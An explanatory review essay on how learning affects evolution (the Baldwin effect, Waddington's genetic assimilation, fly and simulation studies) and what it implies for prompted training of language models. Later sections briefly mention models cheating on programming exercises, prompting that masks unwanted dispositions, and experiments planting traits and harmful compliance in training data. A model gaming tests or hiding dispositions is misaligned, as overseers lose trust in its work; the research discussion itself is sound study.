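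Without learning, the population made no progress, because at 50 errors the differences in fitness were so much smaller than the fitness floor that chance alone determined who reproduced. With learning, the average number of inherited errors fell from 50 to about 6.2 and stayed there. Halving the chance of redrawing each symbol slowed evolution but lowered the final average to 1.4. When Red'ko switched off the strong learning at generation 1,000, the number of errors dropped at once and the population found the best genotype.

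The size of the hiding effect follows from his formula. Strong learning corrects an inherited error three times out of four, so the error reduces expected fitness by only about 16 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with weaker learning and 63 per cent with none. Mutation changes about one symbol per organism per generation. The number of errors stops changing when selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, so weaker selection leaves more errors in the population.

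A population that never learned would have stayed at 50 errors, and one that kept learning stayed at about six. Learning had to bring the population close enough for selection to work without it, and then stop. The equivalent for a language model would be to supply a helpful prompt early in training and withdraw it later.

This result depends on some favourable assumptions. Red'ko's organisms can check each symbol separately against the right answer, which makes learning far easier than in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where only the complete solution counts. Evolution also needed learning at the start because of how the program chose parents. When Red'ko changed the program to always keep the better half of the population, however small the differences, evolution without learning reached the best genotype in roughly a hundred generations.

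### Which parts of a trait become inborn

*What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2020) examines which traits become genetically fixed when assimilation stops partway. It simulates 1,000 organisms with ten traits and one gene for each trait. An organism always acquires a trait if the gene is fixed, and acquires it with some probability, usually one half, if the gene is plastic. The only disadvantage of learning in this model is that it sometimes fails. Selection favours the fixed allele, but mutation mostly produces plastic ones, so the frequencies of the alleles for each gene settle where selection and mutation balance.

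The share of fixed alleles was higher for traits that contributed more to fitness, were harder to learn, or had other traits depending on them. When each trait in a chain was useful only if the organism had also acquired the earlier ones, the early traits became fixed more than the late ones. Plasticity remained in traits that were easy to learn or that organisms could do without.

Morgan and colleagues then made learning social, so that a trait was easier to acquire if more of the previous generation had it. The result depended most on how easy a trait was to learn once it was common. About 90 per cent of alleles were fixed if organisms never learned a common trait, but only about 10 per cent were if they always learned it, which is close to the level that mutation alone would produce. In some versions, a trait became easy to learn only after most of the population had it. The fixed allele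 spread at first, which made the trait common and therefore easy to learn. Reliable social learning then reversed the assimilation, and the fixed allele declined.

To check that these results didn't depend on simulated learning, Morgan and colleagues replaced the simulated learners with people. They recruited 2,400 participants online, in 40 successive generations of 60. Each participant had 15 seconds to study eight cartoon amoebas sorted into good and bad, then had to sort them from memory. Each also had an invented genome of eight genes, one per amoeba. A fixed allele counted as a correct answer whatever the participant said. The program picked parents according to their scores and passed their genes, with mutations, to the next 60 people.

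The amoebas differed in colour, in the colour of the nucleus and in whether they had spots. When the rule used only one of these features, participants got 99 per cent right by themselves, and 28 per cent of alleles were fixed in the final generation, compared with the 25 per cent expected from mutation alone. When the rule combined two features, accuracy fell to 89 per cent and 42 per cent of alleles were fixed. When the rule was simple but had exceptions, accuracy was 85 per cent and 60 per cent of alleles were fixed. In that last condition, participants were right about the exceptions only 73 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of the alleles for the exceptions were fixed, compared with 55 per cent for the other amoebas.

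This is good evidence that selection can pick out the particular items that real learners find hard. But the genetics were entirely artificial. Participants never knew what genes they had, a fixed allele was always right and carried no penalty, and the correct answers never changed over the 40 generations. To exclude inattentive participants, the researchers also replaced 460 people who did badly on the easiest rule, which would have made that rule look a little easier than it was.

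This suggests that if a model is trained with a prompt that works well in most cases and badly in a few, training should build in the behaviour for those few cases rather than for the rest.

### When learning changes the destination

In all of these simulations, learners and non-learners evolve toward the same best genotype, and learning affects only whether and how quickly they reach it. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, describe a case where learning changes which genotype the population evolves toward. They call this the Baldwin veering effect.

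In one simulation, animals live on a grid with two kinds of food that alternate with the seasons. Each animal inherits an aptitude between 0 and 1. A value near one end makes it good at gathering one food and bad at gathering the other, and a value in the middle makes it mediocre at both. Animals that couldn't learn evolved into two groups of specialists, one towards each extreme. Animals that could adjust their skill during their lives evolved towards the middle, where they could reach either skill quickly when the season changed.

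A simple formula from Bennati and colleagues reproduces this. Suppose the two foods are equally common over the year and an animal's success at gathering a food is the square of its skill at it. Without learning, specialists do better, because a specialist scores 1 on one food and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.5, while an animal in the middle scores 0.25 on both. If every animal can shift its skill by up to 0.5 in either direction, the animal in the middle can reach full skill at both foods and scores 1. The specialist can raise its weaker skill only to 0.5, so it averages 0.625.

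When learning is much slower than the seasons, the best aptitude shifts only part of the way to the middle. If learning is faster and carries no fitness penalty, a range of aptitudes does equally well and selection no longer favours one over another, which is the hiding effect again. Bennati and colleagues say that veering depends only on how the speed of learning compares with the length of the seasons, but their formula suggests that it also depends on how rewarding intermediate skills are. If these skills were more rewarding than in this example, generalists would win even without learning, and learning would have nothing to change. The model has just two foods and one gene, and they present it as a proof of concept.

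A model that always has helpful context during training may acquire a different disposition, suited to using context, rather than a weaker version of the one it would otherwise have acquired.

In *Personality Requires Struggle*, Resendez Prado (2026) studied whether learning also makes separate populations more different from each other. His chess players consist of a fixed program that proposes moves and an evolved set of small neural networks that adjusts the program's preferences. He ran 20 populations of 20 players for 50 generations. In ten of the populations, the players also learned, because their networks changed slightly during each game in response to how it was going. These changes were not inherited. He measured playing style by how often a player chose the move that the fixed program ranked highest.

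At generation 11, the populations with learning were more alike than those without. By generation 34 they had become more varied. At the end, their best players' agreement with the fixed program ranged from 31.7 to 54.1 per cent, with a variance 2.36 times that of the populations without learning. Resendez Prado suggests that every population learns the same lessons early on, and that learning later amplifies inherited differences in how they evaluate positions.

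The statistics are too weak to settle the matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.78 to 6.35, which includes 1, the value for no difference, and two significance tests give conflicting results. A very strong trend across generations is less convincing than it looks, because each generation descends from the one before, so the generations are not independent measurements. Resendez Prado doesn't claim to have demonstrated the full Baldwin effect, which would require following the players for hundreds of generations to see whether learned preferences became inborn.

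### Evolving the starting point of a neural network

Most of the learners described so far improve by guessing, but neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates and applies small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors. To study evolution in such networks, researchers can treat the starting weights as genes. Each network trains for a while, the program scores it, and its offspring inherit a slightly mutated copy of the weights it had before training.

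*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) compared this with model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, an engineering method for finding starting weights that make later learning fast. MAML calculates how each starting weight affects performance after training, which becomes impractical if the training is long, whereas evolution uses only the final score. In the first test, a network had to reproduce a wave after seeing ten points on it and taking five steps of gradient descent. The wave's height and position changed from one lifetime to the next. The evolved networks did about as well as MAML, although MAML needs less data in simple cases like this one. The example network shown in the paper drew a wave of the right general shape before any training, so evolution had already built in what the tasks had in common, and the network had to learn only what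 varied between them.

They then evolved controllers for a simulated running cheetah under three kinds of inheritance. Darwinian controllers couldn't learn. Baldwinian ones learned, but went back to their inherited weights before each 30-second run. Lamarckian ones kept what they had learned from run to run and passed it on to their offspring. Hinton and Nowlan had pointed out that Lamarckian inheritance would be very difficult for an animal, which would have to work backwards from an acquired trait to the genes that could produce it. In a neural network, the inherited and learned weights have the same format, so a program can copy the learned weights directly to the offspring.

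Lamarckian inheritance worked best when the simulated cheetah's target speed rose slightly from one run to the next, because the solution to one run was a good starting point for the following one. When the cheetah had to alternate between running forwards and backwards, Baldwinian inheritance worked best. Lamarckian inheritance did worst, and its controllers only ever learned to run backwards. The speed of learning, which was also inherited, evolved to high values under Baldwinian inheritance on this task but fell almost to zero under Lamarckian inheritance.

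Fernando and colleagues ran the second task only five times, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the reason for the Lamarckian failure is fairly clear. No fixed behaviour can succeed at both directions, so complete assimilation was impossible. Instead, a readiness to learn either direction became inborn. This disposition would be hard to notice in a test that gave the network no chance to learn.

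They also describe a 1991 experiment by Keesing and Stork on networks that learned to recognise digits. Too much or too little training in each lifetime slowed the evolution of the starting weights. Assimilation was considerably faster when the amount of training varied randomly between individuals than when it was fixed, because some networks always received very little training, so their scores reflected inherited differences.

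In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) simulated creatures whose bodies evolve but whose brains are not inherited. Each creature has a head and up to ten limbs. It starts with a random neural network and learns to move over five million interactions with its surroundings. The program then compares four creatures at a time and makes a mutated copy of the best one's body. Each run starts with 576 bodies and trains about 4,000 in total, in one of three environments. The easiest is flat ground, and the hardest involves pushing a box over obstacles.

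Within ten generations, the best creatures needed on average half as long to reach a fixed standard. This is surprising, because the program scored creatures only at the end of learning, which in Mayley's algebra removes the advantage of having less to learn. Gupta and colleagues attribute the speedup to a correlation between final performance and ease of control. Stable bodies that used little energy tended to have both, so selecting for performance also made creatures easier to control. The fixed training time probably helped too. Mayley's result assumes that every creature finishes learning, but here a creature still improving when time ran out scored lower than it could have.

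In the experiment, evolution made a behaviour easier to learn, but it could not have made walking inborn, because every brain started out random. The explanation also rests on correlations between energy use, speed of learning and final performance, from three runs in each environment.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) found an even sharper separation between what a network can do before training and what it can learn. They also scored networks only after training and passed their pre-training weights to the next generation. In one task, a network had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks managed about 5 steps without training, no better than networks with random weights, which managed about 7. Even so, the untrained evolved networks'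 choices of left or right matched those of fully trained networks more often than chance.

In the other task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Each network trained for 100 passes through the data before the program scored it. Over 4,000 generations, performance before training stayed flat or got worse, but the training needed to reach more than 99 per cent accuracy fell from 1,597 passes to 148. Tests of untrained networks would have missed this improvement.

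The journal eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* as a preprint in August 2026, and judged the work useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer points out that the method closely resembles earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues, and that the results probably depend heavily on the choice of 100 passes. Another asks for a baseline that would show how much selection contributes.

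A control for random drift seems important. Each generation adds a small random change to every weight, and over 4,000 generations these changes alone could move a typical weight to about 0.6 from zero, whereas all the weights began between −0.1 and 0.1. Larger starting weights can change how fast a network learns even if selection didn't favour them. The obvious control would be to let the weights drift for 4,000 generations with parents picked at random, and then count how many passes those networks need to learn.

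## Experiments on living populations

Simulations show how learning can affect evolution under rules a programmer has chosen. Experiments on animals are slower and rarer, and the best-known ones don't involve learning. In the 1950s Waddington used fruit flies to test whether a trait that at first needs an outside trigger can become inborn.

### The crossveinless wing

In a fruit fly's wing, a short vein called the posterior crossvein links two of the long ones. Waddington started with a strain from wild flies in Edinburgh and found no break in this vein when the flies grew up at normal temperatures. But when he heated pupae about a day old to 40 °C for four hours, 34 per cent of the adults emerged with this vein broken or missing, and he called these flies crossveinless.

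He then bred two lines and gave the pupae of both a heat shock in every generation. In one line he let only crossveinless flies become parents, and in the other only flies whose wings had stayed normal. By generation 23, 97 per cent of shocked flies were crossveinless in the line bred for the defect, compared with 14 per cent in the line bred against it. Waddington improved the timing of the shock in generation 5, which explains part of the early rise in crossveinless flies. But both lines got the same treatment, so the difference between them must come from the choice of parents.

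In each generation Waddington also let some pupae from the crossveinless line develop without a shock. None of them had the defect until generation 14, when a few did, and by generation 16 it appeared in 1 to 2 per cent. He mated the affected flies with one another and, with further selection, produced four lines in which 67 to 95 per cent of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C without any shock. At 18 °C the figure was at least 99 per cent, even though the trait had first appeared in response to heat.

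The change of method in generation 16 matters because soon afterwards more than 95 per cent of shocked flies had the defect. Choosing parents from among them could then do little to separate flies that needed the shock from flies that didn't. The lines with high rates came from parents that had shown the defect without the shock. Houghton's simulated groups likewise stalled until he rewarded organisms that could have succeeded alone.

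### What the shock revealed

Waddington thought that selection had made the defect more common and its development more stable, until the defect appeared even without the heat. He doubted that the shock had caused new mutations. The lines had responded to selection immediately, and the defect depended on many genes, so many mutations would have had to arise at once in many flies.

The biologist John Maynard Smith gave a simpler explanation, which Mayley reports and prefers. Normal development hides inherited differences, but an unusual environment exposes them, and selection can then act on them. Maynard Smith also objected that the new trait varied too much for its development to have become stable. Waddington's figures support this objection. In one of the four lines, 23 per cent of flies still had normal wings several generations later, and the rest had defects of differing severity.

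Maynard Smith also objected that a broken vein doesn't help a fly survive heat, whereas Waddington's theory concerned useful responses. Nijhout's *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes in the development* describes a later experiment by Waddington that partly answers this objection. Waddington raised larvae in nearly lethal concentrations of salt and bred from the survivors for 21 generations. The selected strains had much larger anal papillae, the organs that regulate salt, and tolerated up to twice the salinity of sea water.

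A threshold model makes the idea of hidden differences more precise. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* supposes that each fly produces an activating substance and becomes crossveinless if the amount exceeds a certain level. No fly in the starting population normally produces enough. A heat shock lowers the level required, so the flies that produce the most become crossveinless. Breeding from them raises the average amount until some descendants exceed the level required without a heat shock.

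Waddington's percentages allow a rough calculation if flies' underlying tendency to become crossveinless follows a bell curve whose width stays the same. In generation 16, 85 per cent of shocked flies and about 1.5 per cent of unshocked ones were crossveinless, which puts the thresholds with and without a shock about 3.2 standard deviations apart. In the starting population, 34 per cent of flies responded to the first shocks, and perhaps half would have responded to the better-timed later ones. On these assumptions, between one in 1,500 and one in 7,000 of the original flies would have been crossveinless without a shock. A breeder would struggle to find enough of them to start a line. By shocking the flies, Waddington could identify those closest to the unshocked threshold and start breeding from them at once.

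Raju, Xue and Leibler (2023), in *A theoretical perspective on Waddington's genetic assimilation experiments*, built a model that combines the threshold with Waddington's picture of alternative developmental paths. They note that few experiments have measured genetic assimilation quantitatively, so the choice between the two descriptions may matter less than the lack of data.

### Differences that selection cannot reach

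Selection can't remove a harmful gene variant if its bearers develop and behave like the rest of the population. Such variants, which biologists call cryptic genetic variation, build up over generations, and many can take effect at once when the environment changes.

Nijhout's main example is Hsp90, a protein that binds to certain misshapen proteins and blocks their activity. In 1998 Rutherford and Lindquist found that fruit flies with faulty Hsp90 developed a wide variety of defects, because genetic variants that the protein had suppressed now had visible effects. A drug that disables Hsp90 has the same effect. When the researchers bred from flies with particular defects, some of the defects partly persisted even in descendants whose Hsp90 worked normally.

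Feedback can also hide differences without blocking anything. Nijhout describes a mathematical model of a network of chemical reactions that cells need to make DNA. An enzyme in this network can work at 70 or even 35 per cent of its normal rate with little effect on the output, because other reactions compensate. If one of the feedbacks weakens, the same differences in enzyme rate begin to change the output.

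Besides slowing progress, the hiding effect can therefore preserve inherited errors for as long as learning corrects most of their consequences. This happened in Red'ko's simulation until he switched off the strong learning. Exposing these errors to selection can endanger the individuals that carry them, but without that exposure the population has no way to lose them. A prompt that masks an unwanted disposition during training would pose the same problem for a language model.

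### A modern repeat of Waddington's experiment

Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, followed Waddington's design with a different defect, extra wing veins, and sequenced the flies' DNA. They used four inbred strains and a population that mixed all four. From the eighth generation, some flies in the mixed population had extra veins without a heat shock, and after further breeding without shocks, all the flies had them.

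Two of the inbred strains died out after three generations of shocks, one never assimilated the trait, and one assimilated it. The strain that assimilated the trait had started with 3.9 times as much genetic variation as the one that never did. Much of the relevant variation was in a stretch of chromosome that some of its flies carried in reverse order. This reversal had prevented inbreeding from making the stretch uniform. Selection there favoured a variant of the gene *Cad96Ca* that was present before the experiment.

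Some biologists had suggested that heat makes mobile DNA jump to new places, creating the variation that selection acts on. Sabarís and colleagues found no new insertion carried by more than half of the DNA copies in an assimilated line. In an earlier repeat of Waddington's work, described on the Genetics Society of America's blog, Genes to Genomes, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found that new mutations can also drive assimilation. So existing variation seems to be enough, though new mutations may contribute in some populations.

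Sabarís and colleagues also bred for extra veins in flies that had never had a heat shock, and the trait spread in those lines too, which makes the shock look less important. This would have been very hard with Waddington's flies if the calculation above is roughly right, but in these flies extra veins occurred often enough at normal temperatures for selection to begin without a shock. In the mixed population, the shocked and unshocked lines ended up with partly different gene variants, so the shock did affect which genes produced the trait. This evidence is fairly good because they ran the mixed-population experiment twice, though they ran the one on the successful inbred strain only once.

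### Fruit flies that could learn

A developing pupa learns nothing from a heat shock. Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested learning directly in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*. Paenke and colleagues call this the first biological experiment to demonstrate the Baldwin effect.

In each generation, Mery and Kawecki put 150 flies from each line in a dark cage for nine hours with two dishes for egg-laying, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple jelly. They replaced the dishes every three hours. They bred the next generation from eggs laid on the favoured fruit, almost always in the last three hours. The favoured fruit was orange for some lines and pineapple for others. Half of the lines in each group also had a chance to learn, because the other fruit contained quinine for the first three hours. Quinine tastes bitter to flies and kills their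 larvae. A fly that remembered the taste would avoid that fruit later, when it no longer contained quinine.

The experiment lasted 47 generations. To measure inborn preference, Mery and Kawecki tested flies from every line without quinine in generations 23 and 46. Paenke and colleagues give these averages for the share of eggs on the favoured fruit:

| Favoured fruit | At the start | Generation 23, no chance to learn | Generation 23, chance to learn |
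|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

The chance to learn roughly doubled the evolutionary change towards pineapple, from 6 percentage points to 13, and reduced the change towards orange from 14 points to 8.

The result for orange held up in generation 46. The result for pineapple is less secure, because insecticide had accidentally killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines in generation 27. The four surviving pineapple lines that had a chance to learn laid 45 to 52 per cent of their eggs on pineapple. The four that had no chance to learn laid 41 to 43 per cent there, about the same as at the start. This difference was statistically significant only when Mery and Kawecki included eggs from the middle three hours as well as the last three.

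Paenke and colleagues explain the opposite results with the gain function, the ratio of fitness with learning to fitness without it. They infer its shape from the results. If learning sped up evolution towards pineapple, the gain must have risen as the inborn preference for pineapple grew stronger, and if learning slowed evolution towards orange, the gain must have fallen as the preference for orange grew stronger. A single curve can fit both results because the pineapple lines started with a weaker preference for their favoured fruit than the orange lines did. The gain would have to peak near an even split between the two fruits and be lower on either side.

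They offer reasons to expect such a curve. Flies that already prefer the favoured fruit have little left to gain. Flies that strongly prefer the other fruit may find that preference hard to overcome, and they seldom visit the favoured fruit to discover that it is better. This last reason fits the experiment badly, because the flies learned from the bitter taste of the other fruit, and those that preferred it would have tasted it most.

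Paenke and colleagues also simulated flies with a gain curve that peaked at an even split, and found the same pattern of faster and slower evolution. But they had inferred the shape of the curve from the results they wanted to explain, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is possible. Testing it would require measuring how much flies with different inborn preferences improve by learning, and Mery and Kawecki had no data on this.

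The pineapple lines raise a further difficulty. When Mery and Kawecki gave these flies bitter orange, as in every generation of the experiment, the flies laid no fewer eggs on orange in the last three hours than untrained flies did. It is hard to see how learning could have changed the course of selection if it had no visible effect on the eggs that mattered. Mery and Kawecki suggest that perhaps a tenth of the flies learned, too few to detect, and that these had the strongest inborn preference for pineapple. Or the flies may have learned better in earlier generations, when most of the change took place.

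Mery and Kawecki consider two other explanations. Quinine might have damaged the eggs of flies that ate it, which would favour an inborn dislike of orange whether or not the flies learned. But the same should have happened with the fruits reversed, and there the inborn preference evolved more slowly. The second explanation is that female flies like to lay where others have laid, so a fly with a rare inborn taste for pineapple might follow the others to orange unless learning had already moved them away from it. Mery and Kawecki doubt that the other flies would have had much influence with only 58 per cent of their eggs on orange.

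The experiment is still good evidence that a chance to learn can alter what becomes inborn, and that the direction of the effect can differ between two tasks in the same species, but it doesn't establish why. The 2012 review by Sznajder and colleagues found the same disagreement among mathematical models.

Learning itself also evolved in the experiment. The original flies showed no detectable ability to learn this task, but by generation 46 the lines with a chance to learn were better at it than the others, even though the right answer for each line had never changed. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* (Kawecki, 2010) reviews a decade of selection experiments and concludes that fruit flies have the genetic potential to become much better learners. Whether learning speeds up other genetic change is a separate question, and there is far less experimental work on it. The sorting experiment by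 Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths used real human learners but gave them artificial genes.

### Evidence from the wild

In the strict sense, genetic assimilation occurs when a population moves from one stable environment to another and loses its plasticity. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect* (2017) states that its authors know of no demonstration of this in a natural population. The closest cases are populations that have long lived with a new prey or predator and respond less flexibly than other populations. The researchers who studied them did not measure selection or genetic variation, so other causes could explain the difference. Sabarís and colleagues, however, write that there is ample evidence of assimilation in nature.

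A trait can look assimilated when it isn't, even in the laboratory. Sikkink and colleagues selected nematodes for survival after heat shock, and worms raised at 20 °C came to resist heat much as if they had grown up in warmer conditions. But *Rapid Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Shifting Thresholds of Genetic Assimilation* reports that resistance had also shifted in worms raised at 30 °C. The worms had become more plastic outside the range of the original tests, which a comparison of only two environments would have missed.

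Some field studies look for a weaker pattern, in which a plastic response comes first and genetic change follows in the same direction. *Rapid local adaptation linked with phenotypic plasticity* (2020) compares burying beetles, which raise their young on small carcasses, in two English woods. The beetles in each wood lay clutches that suit the carcasses available there, and the study finds support for three of the four criteria for evolution that starts with plasticity. This result depends on one wood's beetles resembling the ancestors of the other's, which the study infers from fossils, ecology and the beetles' family tree.

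Broader comparisons disagree. *Plasticity leaves a phenotypic signature during local adaptation* (2020) uses experiments that move plants between sites and finds that plasticity appears to lead their adaptation. *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes* (2018) finds that later genetic changes usually undo the initial plastic ones, which counts against the idea that plasticity is generally a stepping stone to genetic adaptation. For human ancestors, *Evolving a Field* (2026) argues that the question will probably stay open until researchers find many more fossils from the same narrow periods.

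Evolution in the same direction as a plastic response would not be enough to show that plasticity helped, since selection could have pushed the population that way without it. *Plasticity leaves a phenotypic signature during local adaptation* acknowledges this and recommends comparing populations that differ in how they generate variation. Mery and Kawecki made such a comparison by giving only some of their lines a chance to learn, and got opposite results for orange and pineapple.

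## From selection to gradient descent: what carries over and what does not

Mery and Kawecki could see how learning affected evolution because they had populations of flies in which some individuals left more offspring than others. A developer training a language model usually has no population to select from and instead changes one set of weights by gradient descent. Part of the theory of learning and evolution still applies, because selection can itself be a form of gradient ascent.

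### Selection as a noisy gradient

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives this for organisms that reproduce asexually and whose genotype is a list of continuous numbers, like the weights of a network. Suppose that the population's genotypes form a narrow bell curve with average m and variance σ². Selection multiplies the height of the curve at each genotype by that genotype's fitness, F. Over a narrow enough range, log F is close to a straight line, and multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. With a single gene, the new average is

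m + σ² × (slope of log F at m)

With many genes, the slope becomes a gradient, which points in the direction where log fitness rises fastest. Engineers use the same rule to train networks, with a learning rate in place of the population's variance. Mutation widens the population's distribution every generation, so the straight-line approximation would eventually fail. Grimmer avoids this by following a narrower part of the population, and choosing that part at random adds noise to the path.

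The correspondence with gradient descent doesn't even require a population. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single network. A program repeatedly proposes a small random change to all its weights and is less likely to accept the change if it makes performance worse. Averaged over many runs, the weights follow gradient descent, though any single run also wanders at random. The match is exact only as the changes become vanishingly small, and it doesn't extend to more elaborate schemes, such as populations of networks that communicate. Neither derivation covers Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, since its genes are discrete, its organisms mate, and without learning there is no fitness gradient to follow.

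Grimmer's equation leads quickly to the gain function. Fitness with learning is fitness without it multiplied by the gain, so the slope of log fitness with learning is the original slope plus the slope of the log gain. Learning therefore speeds up evolution where the gain rises in the direction of selection, as Paenke and colleagues proved by a different method. We can ask the same question about a language model, which is whether a prompt makes the slope that training climbs steeper or flatter.

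### A small model of prompted training

The model in this subsection is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not describe any real network. Let θ be the log-odds of some behaviour when there is no special prompt. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the behaviour occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't, so θ = 0 means 50 per cent and θ = −3 means 4.7 per cent. A prompt adds b to the log-odds, and the chance of the behaviour with the prompt is then

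p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + b)))

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour raises log p, whose slope with respect to θ is 1 − p. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, whose slope is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between showing the behaviour and not showing it. In the table, that difference is 1 and θ starts at −3. The "push" is the slope, which determines how fast training changes θ.

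| Strength of prompt (b) | Chance of the behaviour | Supervised push on θ | Reinforcement push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In supervised training, any prompt that makes the behaviour more likely weakens the push, because less error is left to correct. The arithmetic is the same as for constant learning on Paenke and colleagues' S-shaped curve, where learning always slowed evolution. If θ rises at the rate of the push, the unprompted behaviour takes about 36 times as long to go from 4.7 to 50 per cent with b = 5 as with no prompt. In this model, a prompt that stays in place therefore delays the unprompted behaviour but never prevents it.

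Reinforcement learning works differently because it needs some attempts to go better than others. With no prompt, 46 per cent of batches of 16 attempts contain no success, and with b = 8, 90 per cent contain no failure. In both kinds of batch, the algorithm has no difference between attempts to learn from. A prompt of moderate strength produces a mixture of successes and failures and more than doubles the push. Some reinforcement learning algorithms divide rewards by how much they vary within a batch, which narrows the differences in the last column without changing their order.

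The same prompt can speed up training at first and soon slow it down. At θ = −3, a prompt with b = 5 speeds up reinforcement learning. Once θ passes −2.5, where the unprompted rate is only 8 per cent, training would be faster without the prompt, and by θ = 0 it would be 38 times faster. Red'ko's simulated organisms likewise needed strong learning to get near the best genotype, then did better when he switched learning off.

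### Explaining a behaviour away

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) derive a more general form of the supervised result that covers whole responses instead of a single behaviour. They want to explain inoculation prompting, the method Wichers and colleagues used against cheating on programming exercises.

They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible new model gives each response y a probability proportional to

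(original probability of y) × e^(reward of y / β)

This formula also works in reverse. Given a set of training responses, it yields the reward that would have produced them, apart from a constant that makes no difference. A response that is much more common in the training data than in the original model's output has a high implied reward. With an inoculation prompt in place, the right comparison is with what the original model would have written after reading that prompt. This gives

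implied reward with the prompt = implied reward without it − β log (probability of y with the prompt / probability of y without it)

The last term is the part of the response that the prompt already accounts for. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away", because one cause of an observation makes another less necessary to explain it. If the sprinkler was on, wet grass is weaker evidence of rain. In the small model above, with θ = −3 and training data that always show the behaviour, the implied reward without a prompt is 3.05β. A prompt with b = 5 accounts for 2.92β of this and leaves 0.13β to learn.

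They also adapt the idea to preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two responses. At the start, the pull towards the better response has a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this falls to 0.05 if the prompt already favours that response by 3 units of log-odds.

The derivation shows how much a model still has to learn while the prompt is present. Bhalla and colleagues then make an important assumption, that once the prompt is removed, the model's behaviour will have changed by exactly that amount. But a network could learn the remainder in a form that works only alongside the prompt, or change in ways that the formula doesn't include.

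Their tests gave mixed results. Most of them trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using the training stages and public data behind OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. In the simplest test, they planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. They rewrote the responses in 5 per cent of the supervised examples to show the trait, then made responses with the trait the preferred choice for 5 per cent of the preference prompts. Inoculation prompts during preference training substantially reduced these traits, though some more than others. This was a favourable case because the researchers knew which trait they had planted and could ask for it explicitly in the prompt.

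Habits that were already in the data were harder to deal with. The preference data made models use more bold text, tables, emojis and other formatting. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, by inoculation or by several other methods, the rest usually changed too. The same data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Only the experiments on this problem included actual OLMo models. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement in those experiments, so the researchers did not report their results. Subtracting a score for the unwanted feature directly from the reward worked most consistently.

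Bhalla and colleagues attribute the main failures to their formula's assumption that the reward is a sum of contributions from independent concepts. Bold text and tables tend to occur together, so a prompt or a score that accounts for one partly accounts for the other. Something similar may have happened with harmful requests, because complying with them has a lot in common with ordinary helpfulness. Another possibility, based on the small model, is that the prompts didn't make the behaviour much more likely and so left most of the push intact.

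### How far a prompted update reaches

The small model has a single θ, so anything it learns with a prompt counts in full without one. Real networks have billions of weights, and a prompted response may depend on different ones from an unprompted response. The overlap, s, measures this. It is the effect of a prompted update on the unprompted log-odds, divided by the effect of an equally strong unprompted update. (In terms of gradients, it is the dot product of the prompted and unprompted gradients of the log-odds, divided by the squared length of the unprompted one.)

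If s is 1, the table above holds. If s is 0, training with the prompt doesn't change unprompted behaviour, and whatever the model learns appears only when the prompt is present. The overlap can also be negative, and then training with the prompt makes the unprompted behaviour rarer. With θ = −3 and b = 5, reinforcement learning with the prompt builds the unprompted behaviour faster than training without it only if s is above 0.43. Theory alone doesn't provide a value for s, and s may differ between two prompts that have the same effect on behaviour.

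There is some theory on a related matter, which is whether a change in the weights could do the work of a prompt. In each layer of a transformer, a component called attention gathers information from the context and passes the result to an ordinary network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing the context and changing W in the right way gives exactly the same output. If attention produces a without the context and a′ with it, the smallest change that works is

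ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

The idea is easy to check with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices. Let W be 3, and let attention produce 2 without the context and 4 with it. The layer computes 3 × 4 = 12 with the context, and it gets the same 12 without the context if W is 6. But the W that matches the context depends on which word the model is processing. If attention at another word produces 5 without the context and 7 with it, the layer computes 3 × 7 = 21 with the context, and the matching W is 21 / 5 = 4.2. So no single fixed change to W reproduces the context's effect exactly at every word. The change is "small" in that it is the smallest that works for a given word and has a very simple structure, but it can still be large compared with W.

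Dherin and colleagues checked the mathematics on a ten-layer transformer they had trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. The outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million. They then used a single-layer transformer to look for one fixed weight change that could replace a context across many inputs. The approximation improved as they based it on more inputs, up to 100, and it also worked on inputs they had not used. They also found that the weight changes implied by a context pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

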